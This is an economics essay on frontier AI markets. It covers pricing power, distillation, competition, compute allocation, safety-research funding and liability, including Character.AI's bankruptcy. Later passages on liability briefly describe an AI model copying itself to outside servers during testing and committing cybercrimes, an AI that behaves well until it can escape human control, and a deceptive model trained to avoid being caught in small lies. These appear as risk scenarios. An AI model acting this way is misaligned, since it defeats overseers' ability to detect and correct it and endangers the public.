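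According to Anthropic's filing, price reductions and discounts during the price war reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while total revenue rose by $5.4 billion. In a true commodity market, a firm whose rivals had just made cuts of this size would have had to match them or lose most of its customers, but Anthropic did neither.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this to a period of weaker model quality relative to OpenAI and others. If so, revenue depends on a developer's lead over its rivals, as the pricing formula implies. But the evidence is thin, because OpenAI also cut prices and released Astra in the third quarter, and usage may dip in summer anyway.

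### How rivals catch up

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no other model matched it. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with models that surpassed the original version. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months.

Some of these rivals made their own discoveries, while others learned from published research or from new employees who brought unpublished ideas with them. A developer that releases its model's weights gives others the finished model. Any company with chips can then offer it to customers, and since none of these hosts paid for the training, competition among them drives the price towards the cost of inference. That price becomes the $c$ in the formula above for every developer whose model is not clearly better.

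Korinek and Vipra attribute Meta's decision to give away its Llama models, which were expensive to train, to the company's market position. Meta earned its money from advertising, so free models did not undercut its own sales, and its first Llama was too far behind the frontier to attract paying customers. Once a model exists, another copy costs almost nothing, so a price of zero is also best for users, but it brings in no money to train the next model.

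The best open-weight models at the end of 2026 are Chinese, and they trail the best American models by some months. The length of this lag matters a great deal to a developer's plans. If the model that earns $1 billion a month while it leads cost $4 billion to develop, it makes a profit of $2 billion with a six-month lag but loses $1 billion with a three-month lag. A free rival can end those earnings once it is good enough for most of the work that customers buy, even if it is not the best model.

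Distillation costs less than repeating the leader's research. The imitator sends a stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Ten billion tokens of answers from a flagship model at $50 per million tokens would cost $500,000. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. The imitator's total costs would be higher than $500,000 because it still needs a capable base model of its own, but the leader would receive only $500,000 for answers that help train a competing model.

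The law gives the leading developer little protection against imitation. Distillation is a common technique and not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, but a contract is hard to enforce against a foreign company that may have used other people's accounts. By contrast, a drug company with a patent can keep copies off the market for years, even though any competent chemist could make them.

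On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had already defended the practice as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American developers could lengthen their lead considerably by policing their accounts better, but if distillation is only one of several factors, the lag would stay short even without it.

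### One winner, many or none

Korinek and Vipra see a tendency towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the whole market at a lower cost than several could. Suppose developers together earn $R$ a year after paying for inference, and each must spend $F$ a year to stay at the frontier. At most $R/F$ developers can then break even. If $R$ is $60 billion and $F$ is $20 billion, the limit is three. If $R$ then doubles every year while $F$ triples, the limit falls to two after one year and one after two.

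Other forces work in the same direction. One general model serves many industries, so its owner can spread the training cost across them. Users tend to stay with the model they know, and their conversations supply some training data. The best engineers want to work at firms with plenty of chips. A leading firm could also widen its lead by using AI to improve its AI. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early internet platforms, which lost money for years until a few survivors could charge monopoly prices.

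The two economists also give reasons why AI may turn out differently. ChatGPT users gain little when another person joins, whereas a social network is useless without other members. Data may help a follower more than a leader if each additional batch improves a model less than the one before. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, so a newcomer with enough money could still enter the market. Above all, the market is growing along with the cost of serving it, and in 2024 they could not tell which would grow faster.

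So far, revenue has kept up with rising costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a fivefold increase from roughly $5 billion a year earlier. Spending on computing for frontier models grows about threefold a year, according to a long-run estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite. The comparison is rough because the two firms count revenue differently and the cost estimate dates from 2023. One exceptional year is also a poor guide to the next. But there is no sign yet in these figures that rising costs leave room for only one developer.

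On the commodity view, developers may all fail to make money because their models are close substitutes and customers can switch by changing a few lines of code. In a blind comparison of the top two models in November 2024, users would have preferred the leader's answers about 55 percent of the time. Kahn's reading of the prospectus supports part of this view. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic's revenue for that quarter.

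Developers can try to keep prices above cost by selling applications instead of tokens. PitchBook attributes Anthropic's strength to Claude Code, a programming tool that companies have built into their systems for testing and releasing software. It puts the tool's share of the market for business coding at 54 percent and argues that switching costs last longer than benchmark leads. In the formula, the application raises $s$, so the price can stay above cost even when $v$ is zero. Anthropic is also offering discounts for multi-year contracts with minimum spending, which raise $s$ by legally committing customers. The discounts suggest that Anthropic is not sure customers would stay otherwise.

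In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) ask whether an inventor can keep its knowledge from rivals, and whether rivals also need complementary assets that money cannot quickly buy, such as data centres or an established sales network. If rivals can learn what the inventor knows but these assets remain scarce, profit goes to whoever owns the assets. They therefore expect established technology companies to dominate a concentrated market. They think the best hope for open models is a "rogue" giant that gives its own models away to weaken other giants, which is close to what Meta did.

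None of these views fully fits the evidence from 2026. An 85 percent margin over the cost of serving customers is impossible in a pure commodity market, but the market isn't a monopoly either, because several developers are near the frontier. Developers spend nearly all of their margins on staying ahead, and OpenAI spends far more than its entire margin. Most of the margin goes into research, and much of the research money goes to the owners of chips and data centres.

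### Does competition make bigger models worthwhile?

Competition raises the reward for being ahead but can lower the reward for improvements that rivals will match. Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, study the second effect in a model about electricity. A developer chooses a capability level $x$ between 0 and 1, which requires computing in proportion to $x^{1+\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, doubling capability takes 2.8 times as much computing and energy. The developer raises capability to the frontier if customers' willingness to pay rises at least as fast as the energy bill.

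When Gui and Dai add a second developer, competition reduces both firms' margins and makes them more sensitive to the cost of energy. Suppose a larger model would bring in $3 billion above other costs and use $2 billion of electricity. A developer without rivals would build it. If competition halves what the developer can charge, the model brings in only $1.5 billion and is not worth building. In a market twice as large, it would bring in $3 billion even with competition, and both firms would build. Gui and Dai likewise find that competition restrains developers when the market's potential is moderate but not when it is strong. With revenue growing fivefold in a year, the strong case seems to apply, at least for now. Their model covers a single period, so it leaves out the months of extra profit that a firm gains by being first.

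### Prices for a firm with a mission

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to balance its stockholders' interests against its stated mission and the interests of the people it affects. In *Price of Intelligence*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) ask what such a firm should charge. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

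They begin with Lerner's rule for a firm that cares only about profit:

$$\frac{P - MC}{P} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

$P$ is the price, $MC$ is marginal cost and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of demand, the percentage of sales a firm loses when it raises its price by 1 percent. At $\varepsilon = 3$, the firm charges one and a half times its marginal cost. For a firm with a social mission, Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a term $\mathcal{M}$:

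$$\frac{P - MC}{P} = \frac{\mathcal{M}}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \mathcal{M} = 1 - \mu + \mu D + \lambda L.$$

Here $\mu$ is the weight the firm puts on the public's welfare. A higher $\mu$ lowers the price because cheaper AI benefits more people. $D$ and $L$ are shorthand for two longer expressions. $D$ is positive if the AI competes mainly with poor workers and negative if it competes mainly with rich ones. $L$ measures the damage to the wages of workers whom the AI can replace, and $\lambda$ is the weight the firm puts on avoiding that damage. Both $D$ and $L$ matter less as AI output grows, and $L$ also shrinks as workers move to other jobs.

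Lehr and Restrepo apply the formula to 525 American occupations, assuming in each that AI can do the work at half the cost of a person. A firm that cares only about profit sets its price 32 percent above marginal cost at first, when it still competes with many human workers, and 50 percent above in the long run. A firm that values a dollar of public benefit at 50 cents of profit charges about 15 percent above marginal cost at first and 20 percent later. A firm that cares only about profit and disrupted wages starts above the profit-maximising price, especially where its AI replaces low-paid workers, and lowers its price as displaced workers find other jobs. Concern for the poor hardly changes the result, partly because low-paid workers often live in households that are not poor. The average cashier's household, for example, is at the 42nd percentile of income.

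Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a socially minded developer should mostly refrain from using its market power. They limit this advice to AI that poses no existential risk. If a model could help someone build a weapon, wide and cheap access adds to the danger.

The advice has a second limit, which they do not discuss as such. The firm in their model pays for the computing that runs its AI but has no research costs to recover. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic charged its customers nearly seven times what it cost to serve them. With a markup of 20 percent on the same volume, it would have had less than $0.5 billion to put towards its $9.7 billion bill for research computing. Lower prices would have brought in more customers, but Anthropic would have needed about twenty times the volume to pay that bill, and it was already short of chips.

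## Selling the best model or keeping it inside

A developer that is short of chips can serve more customers only by doing less research. It can sell access to its best model, use the model to build the next one, or enter its customers' markets with products of its own. A profit-seeking firm divides its chips among these uses so that the last chip in each earns the same amount, because otherwise it could earn more by moving a chip from one use to another.

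### The sell-or-use condition

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and puts $K_s$ thousand into sales and $K_r$ thousand into research. Sales earn $60\sqrt{K_s}$ million dollars a month, and research adds $80\sqrt{K_r}$ million to later profits. The figures are invented, and the square roots represent diminishing returns. Differentiating gives the value of the last thousand chips in each use, and the best split makes the two equal:

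$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{K_s}} = \frac{40}{\sqrt{K_r}}.$$

The developer earns the most by using 36,000 chips for customers and 64,000 for research. The last thousand chips are then worth $5 million a month in either use, and the developer makes $1 billion in total, compared with $600 million if it only sold access and $800 million if it only did research. The split depends heavily on the payoff the developer expects from research. If that payoff rose by half, customers would get only 20,000 chips.

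The two uses compete less if the developer can rent more chips. At a rent of $4 million a month per thousand, it would use 100,000 for research and about 56,000 for customers. Rivals rent chips to each other. Willison (2026) quotes a filing in which SpaceX describes training its own model, Grok 5, at its Colossus II data centre while renting capacity there and at Colossus to Anthropic. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under a deal that runs to May 2029, though either side can leave with 90 days' notice. The rule above implies that SpaceX expected to earn less than that by using the chips for Grok, and that Anthropic expected to earn more.

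A developer makes a similar comparison when deciding whether to enter a customer's market. Suppose a company buys $10 of access to draft a contract, has $12 of other costs and sells the draft for $30. If the developer sold the draft itself, its other costs would be $15, so it would earn $15 instead of the $10 it gets for access. It therefore gains by entering, even though its customer has lower costs. If it could charge $18 for access, it would do better to stay out, but competition from rival models may hold the price at $10. Price competition between models thus gives developers a reason to sell applications.

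A developer that competes with its customers risks losing them. According to Sacra, no single customer provided more than 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together provided about a quarter. Competing with any one customer would directly risk at most a tenth of its revenue, though other firms in the same industry might leave too.

### What a sale gives away

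A developer can sell access to its best model while also using it for research, but each chip can serve only one of these uses at a time. A shortage of chips therefore explains why a developer would sell less access, but not why it would sell none. It would keep the model entirely to itself only if selling access also harmed it in some other way.

One danger of selling access is distillation, in which rivals use the model's outputs to improve their own models. In the example above, selling access raises the developer's total from $800 million to $1 billion a month, so it should keep the model inside if the lead it would lose by release is worth more than $200 million a month. This limit is below the $360 million of sales because the chips that serve customers would otherwise be worth something in research. Distillation needs few outputs compared with what a large developer sells, so cutting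 sales by half gives little protection. A developer that fears distillation therefore has reason to sell widely, to sell only to customers it trusts, or not to sell at all.

The other danger is that customers become competitors. A company that builds a programming assistant on someone else's model learns what programmers want and which answers they reject, and it can use this to train its own model. The danger grows with sales, so it acts like a tax on each sale and leads the developer to move some chips from serving customers to research.

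### The research feedback loop

A better model can help its developer build the next one sooner, and the next one is an even better research tool. Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop" in this way as Anthropic's core business plan, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

Selling access shares the research tool with rivals. Suppose access to the best model would multiply the pace of their research by $r$. If the developer holds the model back for a month, rivals do one month's work instead of $r$, so its lead ends up $r-1$ months of work longer than if it had sold access. Holding back pays if

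$$(r-1)\,\pi_1 > \pi_0,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the profit it gives up this month and $\pi_1$ is what an extra month of lead will earn later. If access would double the rivals' pace and both profits are $1 billion, the developer breaks even. If access would speed them up by only 30 percent, an extra month of lead would have to earn more than $3.3 billion.

The value of $r$ depends on how much the model adds to the tools rivals already have. Rivals with nearly equal models gain little from access, so a developer with a small lead has little reason to withhold its model. A developer has the strongest reason to withhold it when it is far ahead and expects its next model to be worth much more than the current one.

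### When a lead becomes permanent

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asks when a temporary lead in AGI turns into lasting dominance. The model compares two economies, not two firms. Let $q$ be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and $d$ its advantage in putting AI to work. Once the initial head start has faded, and if hardware is plentiful,

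$$\dot{q} = \lambda_q q + \beta d, \qquad \dot{d} = \rho q + \lambda_d d.$$

The coefficients $\lambda_q$ and $\lambda_d$ are negative if each gap tends to close by itself, for example through imitation. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and $\rho$ how much better AI encourages wider use. The leader's advantage dies away only if

$$\lambda_q + \lambda_d < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_q\lambda_d > \beta\rho.$$

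Suppose both gaps would shrink by 20 percent a year if nothing added to them, so that $\lambda_q\lambda_d = 0.04$. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead eventually shrinks by about 10 percent a year. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead eventually grows by about 10 percent a year, even though rivals copy as fast as before. If AI improves itself strongly enough to make $\lambda_q$ positive, the lead grows for any values of the other parameters in Sytsma's range. Scarce hardware doesn't guarantee that the follower catches up either, because a richer leader can buy more of it.

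Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters. The gap closed in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. A longer head start made the final gap larger but hardly affected how often the follower caught up.

These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The range for $\lambda_q$ runs from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five in eight draws assume self-reinforcing technology from the start. Roughly 78 percent of those draws reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others, so they account for 96 percent of such gaps. The simulations therefore can't establish how likely permanent dominance is, but they show that it depends mainly on whether AI speeds up its own improvement faster than rivals can copy it.

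A firm's lead is probably harder to make permanent than a country's. Engineers change employers more easily than they change countries, and a firm that has fallen behind can raise money from investors, while the follower in Sytsma's model must rely on its own income. The model also provides an argument against secrecy, because a developer that keeps its AI in-house learns less from its use, which weakens one of the two loops that could sustain its lead.

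### Why developers sell anyway

A developer needs money to buy the chips that keep it ahead. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute and to set up its own data centres. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total compute commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion.

A developer could live on savings instead of sales for a while. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand. Its research computing cost $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and if that cost doubled every six months, the next 18 months would cost about $136 billion. If Anthropic spent the money only on research computing, with nothing for staff or other expenses, it would last nearly as long as the full-speed takeoff in Gan's model. A developer could perhaps afford to stop selling once a takeoff had begun, but not several years before it.

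Competition can also end a developer's refusal to sell. If three developers have equally good models and none sells access, any one of them can win the whole market by starting to sell. The other two then gain little from withholding theirs, because everyone can already buy something as good. OpenAI faced a mild form of this problem in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. Two recent graduates of Brown University published a replica that August, and OpenAI released the original in November.

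Developers still hold models back. According to Gan, Anthropic reports in its prospectus that it has released models late, or restricted access to them at first, to give its safety measures time to catch up. This may well be true, but a firm protecting its research lead would behave the same way, and the secrecy would also make mutual restraint harder by hiding how far ahead it was. How the developer uses the model in the meantime is more informative. A developer worried about misuse by strangers can safely keep using the model for research. But if the worry is that the model might escape human control, research use is dangerous too, and a developer that continues it accepts that risk and gives up only the sales.

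### Where the compute goes

Gan quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning that Anthropic can direct the same capacity to research, model development, customers or internal use. Gan uses the company's accounts to calculate an upper limit on the share of compute that serves paying customers, and cites Epoch AI's estimates for comparison.

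| Developer and period | Share of compute spending | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% | Research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | At least 62% | Everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 73% | Everything except paying customers |

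The last two rows include free users and staff use, so the research share could be lower. Anthropic still put most of its compute into uses that brought in no revenue at the time, even though demand for compute had historically exceeded its capacity. Gan infers that the company values a unit of research compute at more than the revenue that unit would earn from customers.

How much above depends on what extra sales would bring in. In the first half of 2026, each dollar Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in nearly $7. If it could have sold more at the same prices, the last dollar of research computing must have been worth at least that much to it. But if it had to cut prices to sell more, extra sales would have brought in less. At an elasticity of demand of 1.5, they would have brought in a third as much, or about $2.30 per dollar of computing. Gan cites evidence that the short-run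 elasticity for the whole market is just above one, which would make extra sales worth even less. But a single firm faces a higher elasticity than the market because it can win customers from its rivals.

### Who should pay for more safety research

If a regulator required more safety research, the compute would have to come from customers or from capability research. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares the two sources by how much hazard each removes per unit of service that customers lose. Services rise with the square root of the compute customers get, adjusted for the quality of the model. In the main case, customers can lose up to 11.5 percent of the services they would have had during a full-speed takeoff, or about two months' worth, and no capability milestone can arrive more than a year late.

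A developer can take compute for safety research from customers without delaying capability research. Taking the same amount from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard, because safety knowledge has more time to build up before each dangerous step. But it also delays better models and the end of the takeoff period, when capability research stops and frees its chips.

The service lost to that last delay depends on how many of the freed chips can serve customers. If they all can, the customer share jumps to 95 percent at the end, and postponing the jump loses a lot of service. Drawing on customers then removes more hazard per unit of lost service than drawing on research, 0.084 against 0.062. If the customer share can't rise above 45 percent, postponement loses little service and the figure for research rises to 0.111.

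The threshold lies between these cases. In Gan's comparison, customers have 35.2 percent of compute just before the end, and research is the cheaper source if finishing would raise their services by less than 34.3 percent. Because services follow the square root of compute, the customer share after completion must be below

$$0.352 \times 1.343^2 \approx 0.635,$$

or 63.5 percent. Both cases are plausible. Anthropic's unmet demand suggests that customers could use many more chips, but its prospectus also warns that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

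The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change. Above 95 percent, research should pay even if every freed chip can serve customers.

| Change from the baseline | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research has 65% of compute, not 50% | 97.4% | A given cut delays research less |
| Research has 35% of compute | 46.6% | A given cut delays research more |
| Research speed responds less to compute ($\varepsilon = 0.3$, not 0.5) | 98.2% | A given cut delays research less |
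| 90% of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, not 50% | 116.0% | Extra time helps more than extra chips |
| Services follow the fourth root of compute | 239.9% | Customers miss each lost chip more |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services, not 11.5% | 106.5% | Customers have fewer chips left to give |
| Takeoff lasts 9 or 36 months, not 18 | 60.6% or 60.9% | Both sources become cheaper or dearer together |

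The available evidence suggests that a regulator should take chips from capability research. In Gan's calculation, this holds in every case once research has more than 64 percent of compute. Anthropic's figure is at least 73 percent, although that includes free users and staff. The market elasticity of just above one also supports taking chips from research. It implies that customers value each extra chip much less than the one before, so they lose far more when a regulator takes chips from an already small share. At that elasticity, the threshold rises to nearly 60,000 percent.

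In Gan's best-known result, however, all the extra compute for safety is taken from serving customers, because the result uses the baseline research share of 50 percent. Raising the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent for the whole takeoff period lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Doing the extra safety research early lowers it to 51 percent. In that plan, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and returns to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, the same approach reduces it to 14 percent.

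Early safety research does more good than later research because the knowledge reduces all future hazard, and most of the hazard comes late. It also takes less away from customers, since models are weaker and chips fewer at the start. When Gan also allows cuts to capability research, the risk falls by less than one more percentage point in the baseline.

A developer would be unlikely to adopt this plan by itself. Customers would start with less than 17 percent of compute instead of 45 percent, and Gan's model doesn't include prices or revenue, so it can't estimate the effect on the business. The benefit also depends on how productive safety research is. In a test with a quarter of the assumed productivity, the risk at full speed is 98 percent, and nearly tripling the safety share for the whole period lowers it only to 97 percent.

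To enforce such a plan, a regulator would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, and some work advances both. Anthropic has estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, but Gan notes that the figure is based on best-effort labels from a single week.

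## How much of the harm a developer pays for

A regulator needs to require more safety research only if developers would do too little on their own. Even a firm that cares only about profit has an incentive to prevent a catastrophe that would destroy it. A model with a single developer, and so no race to win, can show how strong that incentive is.

### The private and the social choice

Let $z$ be the amount the developer spends on safety, and $p(z)$ the probability of a catastrophe, which falls as $z$ rises. Let $A$ be the most the developer can lose, and $D$ the harm to everyone, including the developer. A profit-seeking developer minimises $z + p(z)A$, its spending plus its own expected loss. The best amount for society minimises $z + p(z)D$. At the minimum,

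$$-p'(z)\,A = 1 \ \text{ for the developer}, \qquad -p'(z)\,D = 1 \ \text{ for society}.$$

The term $-p'(z)$ is how much one more dollar lowers the probability. The developer stops spending once another dollar would reduce its own expected loss by less than a dollar, even if that dollar would save other people a great deal.

If a developer worth $1 trillion caused a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people, the harm would be $80,000 trillion at $10 million a life, roughly the value American agencies use. That is 80,000 times what the developer can lose. The exact total means little, because the $10 million figure reflects what Americans will pay to avoid small risks, and the total is several hundred times the world's yearly output. Even if the harm were a hundred times smaller, it would still be 800 times the developer's loss.

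How far the developer falls short depends on how well safety spending works. The two cases below are invented, and in both, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if the developer spends nothing on safety.

| Effect of safety spending | Developer spends | Best for society | Risk with the developer's choice | Risk with society's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra $1 billion halves the risk | $6.1 billion | $22.4 billion | 0.14% | 1 in 55 million |
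| Spending $z$ billion divides the risk by $1+z$ | $9 billion | $2.8 trillion | 1% | 1 in 28,000 |

If each billion dollars spent on safety halves the risk, the developer spends about a quarter of the ideal amount and leaves the risk 80,000 times higher than it should be. If returns diminish as in the second row, it spends only about 1/300 of the ideal amount. In that case the project may not be worth doing, because safety spending and the remaining risk would together cost society about $5.7 trillion even if the developer spent the ideal amount. The developer's own costs are only $19 billion, so it goes ahead if it expects to earn more than that.

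This calculation leaves out the founders and staff, who would die too. Suppose 10,000 employees each value their own and their families' lives at a total of $40 million. That adds $400 billion to the developer's stake, but the harm is still 57,000 times larger than the stake. This probably understates how much the personal risk restrains the developer, because the person in charge weighs their own death against their own gains. A billionaire founder might refuse a 1 percent chance of dying however much the company stood to earn, but only if they believed the danger was real.

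Some developers also say they put a mission above profit, and Anthropic has a legal duty to balance the two. If a developer actually gave harm to others just 1 percent of the weight it gives its own losses, its effective stake would rise to about $801 trillion. In the halving case, it would then spend $15.8 billion on safety instead of $6.1 billion. Doubling the company's value would add only $1 billion to safety spending. But outsiders can't observe how much weight a developer gives to harm to others, and a developer that cares about the public also counts the diseases its AI might cure, which is a reason to hurry.

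### Would competition matter if only customers were at risk?

On one view, competition makes AI less safe only because outsiders bear the harm. If a dangerous model could harm only its developer and customers, informed customers would pay less for it, and the developer would lose money by neglecting safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds some support for this in economic models of accidents, where legal liability generally matters less when the victims are customers because the market already penalises the firm. That penalty is weaker if customers can't see the danger.

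Competitors may accept more danger to themselves to keep up with each other. Economists compare this to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the highest bidder wins. Two developers that are nearly level might each skip a test that protects only their own company, because a small gain in speed could decide who wins. As in Loury's patent race, each also ignores the harm its effort does to the other, so there is an externality even if the public faces no danger.

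Some of the models Trout reviews suggest that competition can also make safety research unprofitable. Suppose a $1 billion research project would make a model worth $10 more to each customer. A developer with 150 million customers could recover $1.5 billion. If three developers had 50 million customers each, each could recover at most $500 million, so none would pay for the project alone.

So competition can reduce safety even when outsiders bear none of the harm. For a catastrophe, however, harm to outsiders seems to be a much larger problem than competition. The developer in the table had no rivals and still spent far too little on safety, so merging all the developers into one would leave most of the shortfall.

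### Damages that a firm cannot pay

Courts usually make firms pay for harm to outsiders by awarding damages. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed cases where the damages exceed what the injurer owns. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because they can't lose more than they have. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and spend too little on its safety.

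How a firm's limited assets affect its precautions depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose an accident would cause $100 million of harm, and a $2 million precaution would cut its probability from 10 to 5 percent. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $5 million of expected harm. But under strict liability, a firm with $30 million of assets would save only 5 percent of $30 million, or $1.5 million, so it does not take the precaution. Under negligence, the precaution frees the firm from liability altogether, which saves it 10 percent of $30 million, or $3 million, so the firm takes it.

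Shavell finds that firms start to take proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that this ranking can reverse when precautions cost money instead of effort. A firm heading for bankruptcy may spend money on safety that would otherwise go to its victims, which makes precautions cheaper for the firm. Trout notes that this effect matters little for rare catastrophes.

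A negligence rule works well only if courts know what proper care is. Nobody knows which precautions are enough for a frontier AI model, and a developer could meet the usual standard and still cause a disaster. Liability could not be enforced after the worst disasters, because no courts would remain.

A developer that goes bankrupt may have little left for claimants, as the chatbot company Character.AI shows. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Several families had sued it, alleging that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its platform (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. When it filed, it owed more than $50 million (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*).

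In December, the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named two winning bids, one of over $32 million for the platform and one of $20 million from Disney for certain assets, including an intellectual property licence. Only $24.7 million of the platform bid was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Both sales still need court approval. In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company had said it wanted to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as the law allows. Unless claimants could turn to an insurer or a richer defendant, they would then have to share the proceeds with other creditors, and a $500 million verdict might bring them little more than a $50 million one.

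Character.AI's computing cost about $7 million a month in 2026, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to figures from the chief executive's court declaration relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the company's own account, legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but the business was unsustainable even without them. A firm in that position has almost nothing left to lose from another lawsuit, so liability deters it least when it has the strongest reason to cut costs.

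### What victims can claim today

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so victims rely mainly on state law. In his February 2024 paper *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, law professor Gabriel Weil identified two gaps in liability law. Victims had to prove negligence, and courts faced narrow limits on awarding punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish the defendant.

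Victims' legal position has improved somewhat since then. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that Character.AI's app counted as a product where the complaint concerned its design and not the ideas in its chats. The ruling made strict liability for defects possible, but the parties settled before any appeal court could review it. A California law in force since January 2026 stops developers from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. Another, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, or a millionth of the value of a $1 trillion company.

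The European Union goes further for ordinary accidents. A new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI. People can claim for death, injury, property damage and lost data, and courts may presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove. Developers can still defend themselves by showing that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a country removes this defence. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over negligence.

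The European rules are poorly suited to catastrophes because they apply only to products that a company has put on the market. One of Trout's examples of an AI catastrophe is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes. The new directive probably would not cover this case, since the developer had not yet released the model.

### Punitive damages for near misses

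Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the judgment-proof problem. Most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. Weil therefore wants courts to charge for that risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse. Let $p$ be the probability of a catastrophe and $q$ the probability of a near miss. The developer's expected payment equals the expected catastrophic harm if the punitive award is

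$$P = \frac{p\,D}{q}.$$

If a system has a one-in-10-million chance of causing the $80,000 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $8 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 10 percent, the award for one should be $80 billion, which a trillion-dollar company could pay. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 100,000, the award rises to $8 trillion and the company is judgment-proof. Because the award can't exceed $A$, the method covers the whole risk only if near misses are at least $D/A$ times as likely as catastrophes, which is 80,000 times here. That is impossible at the 25 to 75 percent risks in Gan's calculations, because the probability of a near miss would have to exceed 100 percent.

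American courts would also have to allow much larger punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. A near miss that did $10 million of damage would therefore usually support less than $100 million in punitive damages, not $80 billion.

The most dangerous systems may not produce near misses. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* contrasts an AI that reveals its misalignment early, so that its developer can fix it or shut it down, with one that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control. In a post for LawAI, Weil concedes that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that come without warning, and that it can't hold a developer responsible when the developer's progress leads rivals to take less care.

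Another objection is that developers might prevent the near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe, for example by training a deceptive model not to get caught in small lies. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a danger and proposes that punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the risk of the smaller harm is correlated with the risk of catastrophe. Courts would then award the most for harms that developers can prevent only by making the system safer. This is sensible in principle, but a court would have to estimate how much each kind of fix reduces a danger that nobody has yet observed.

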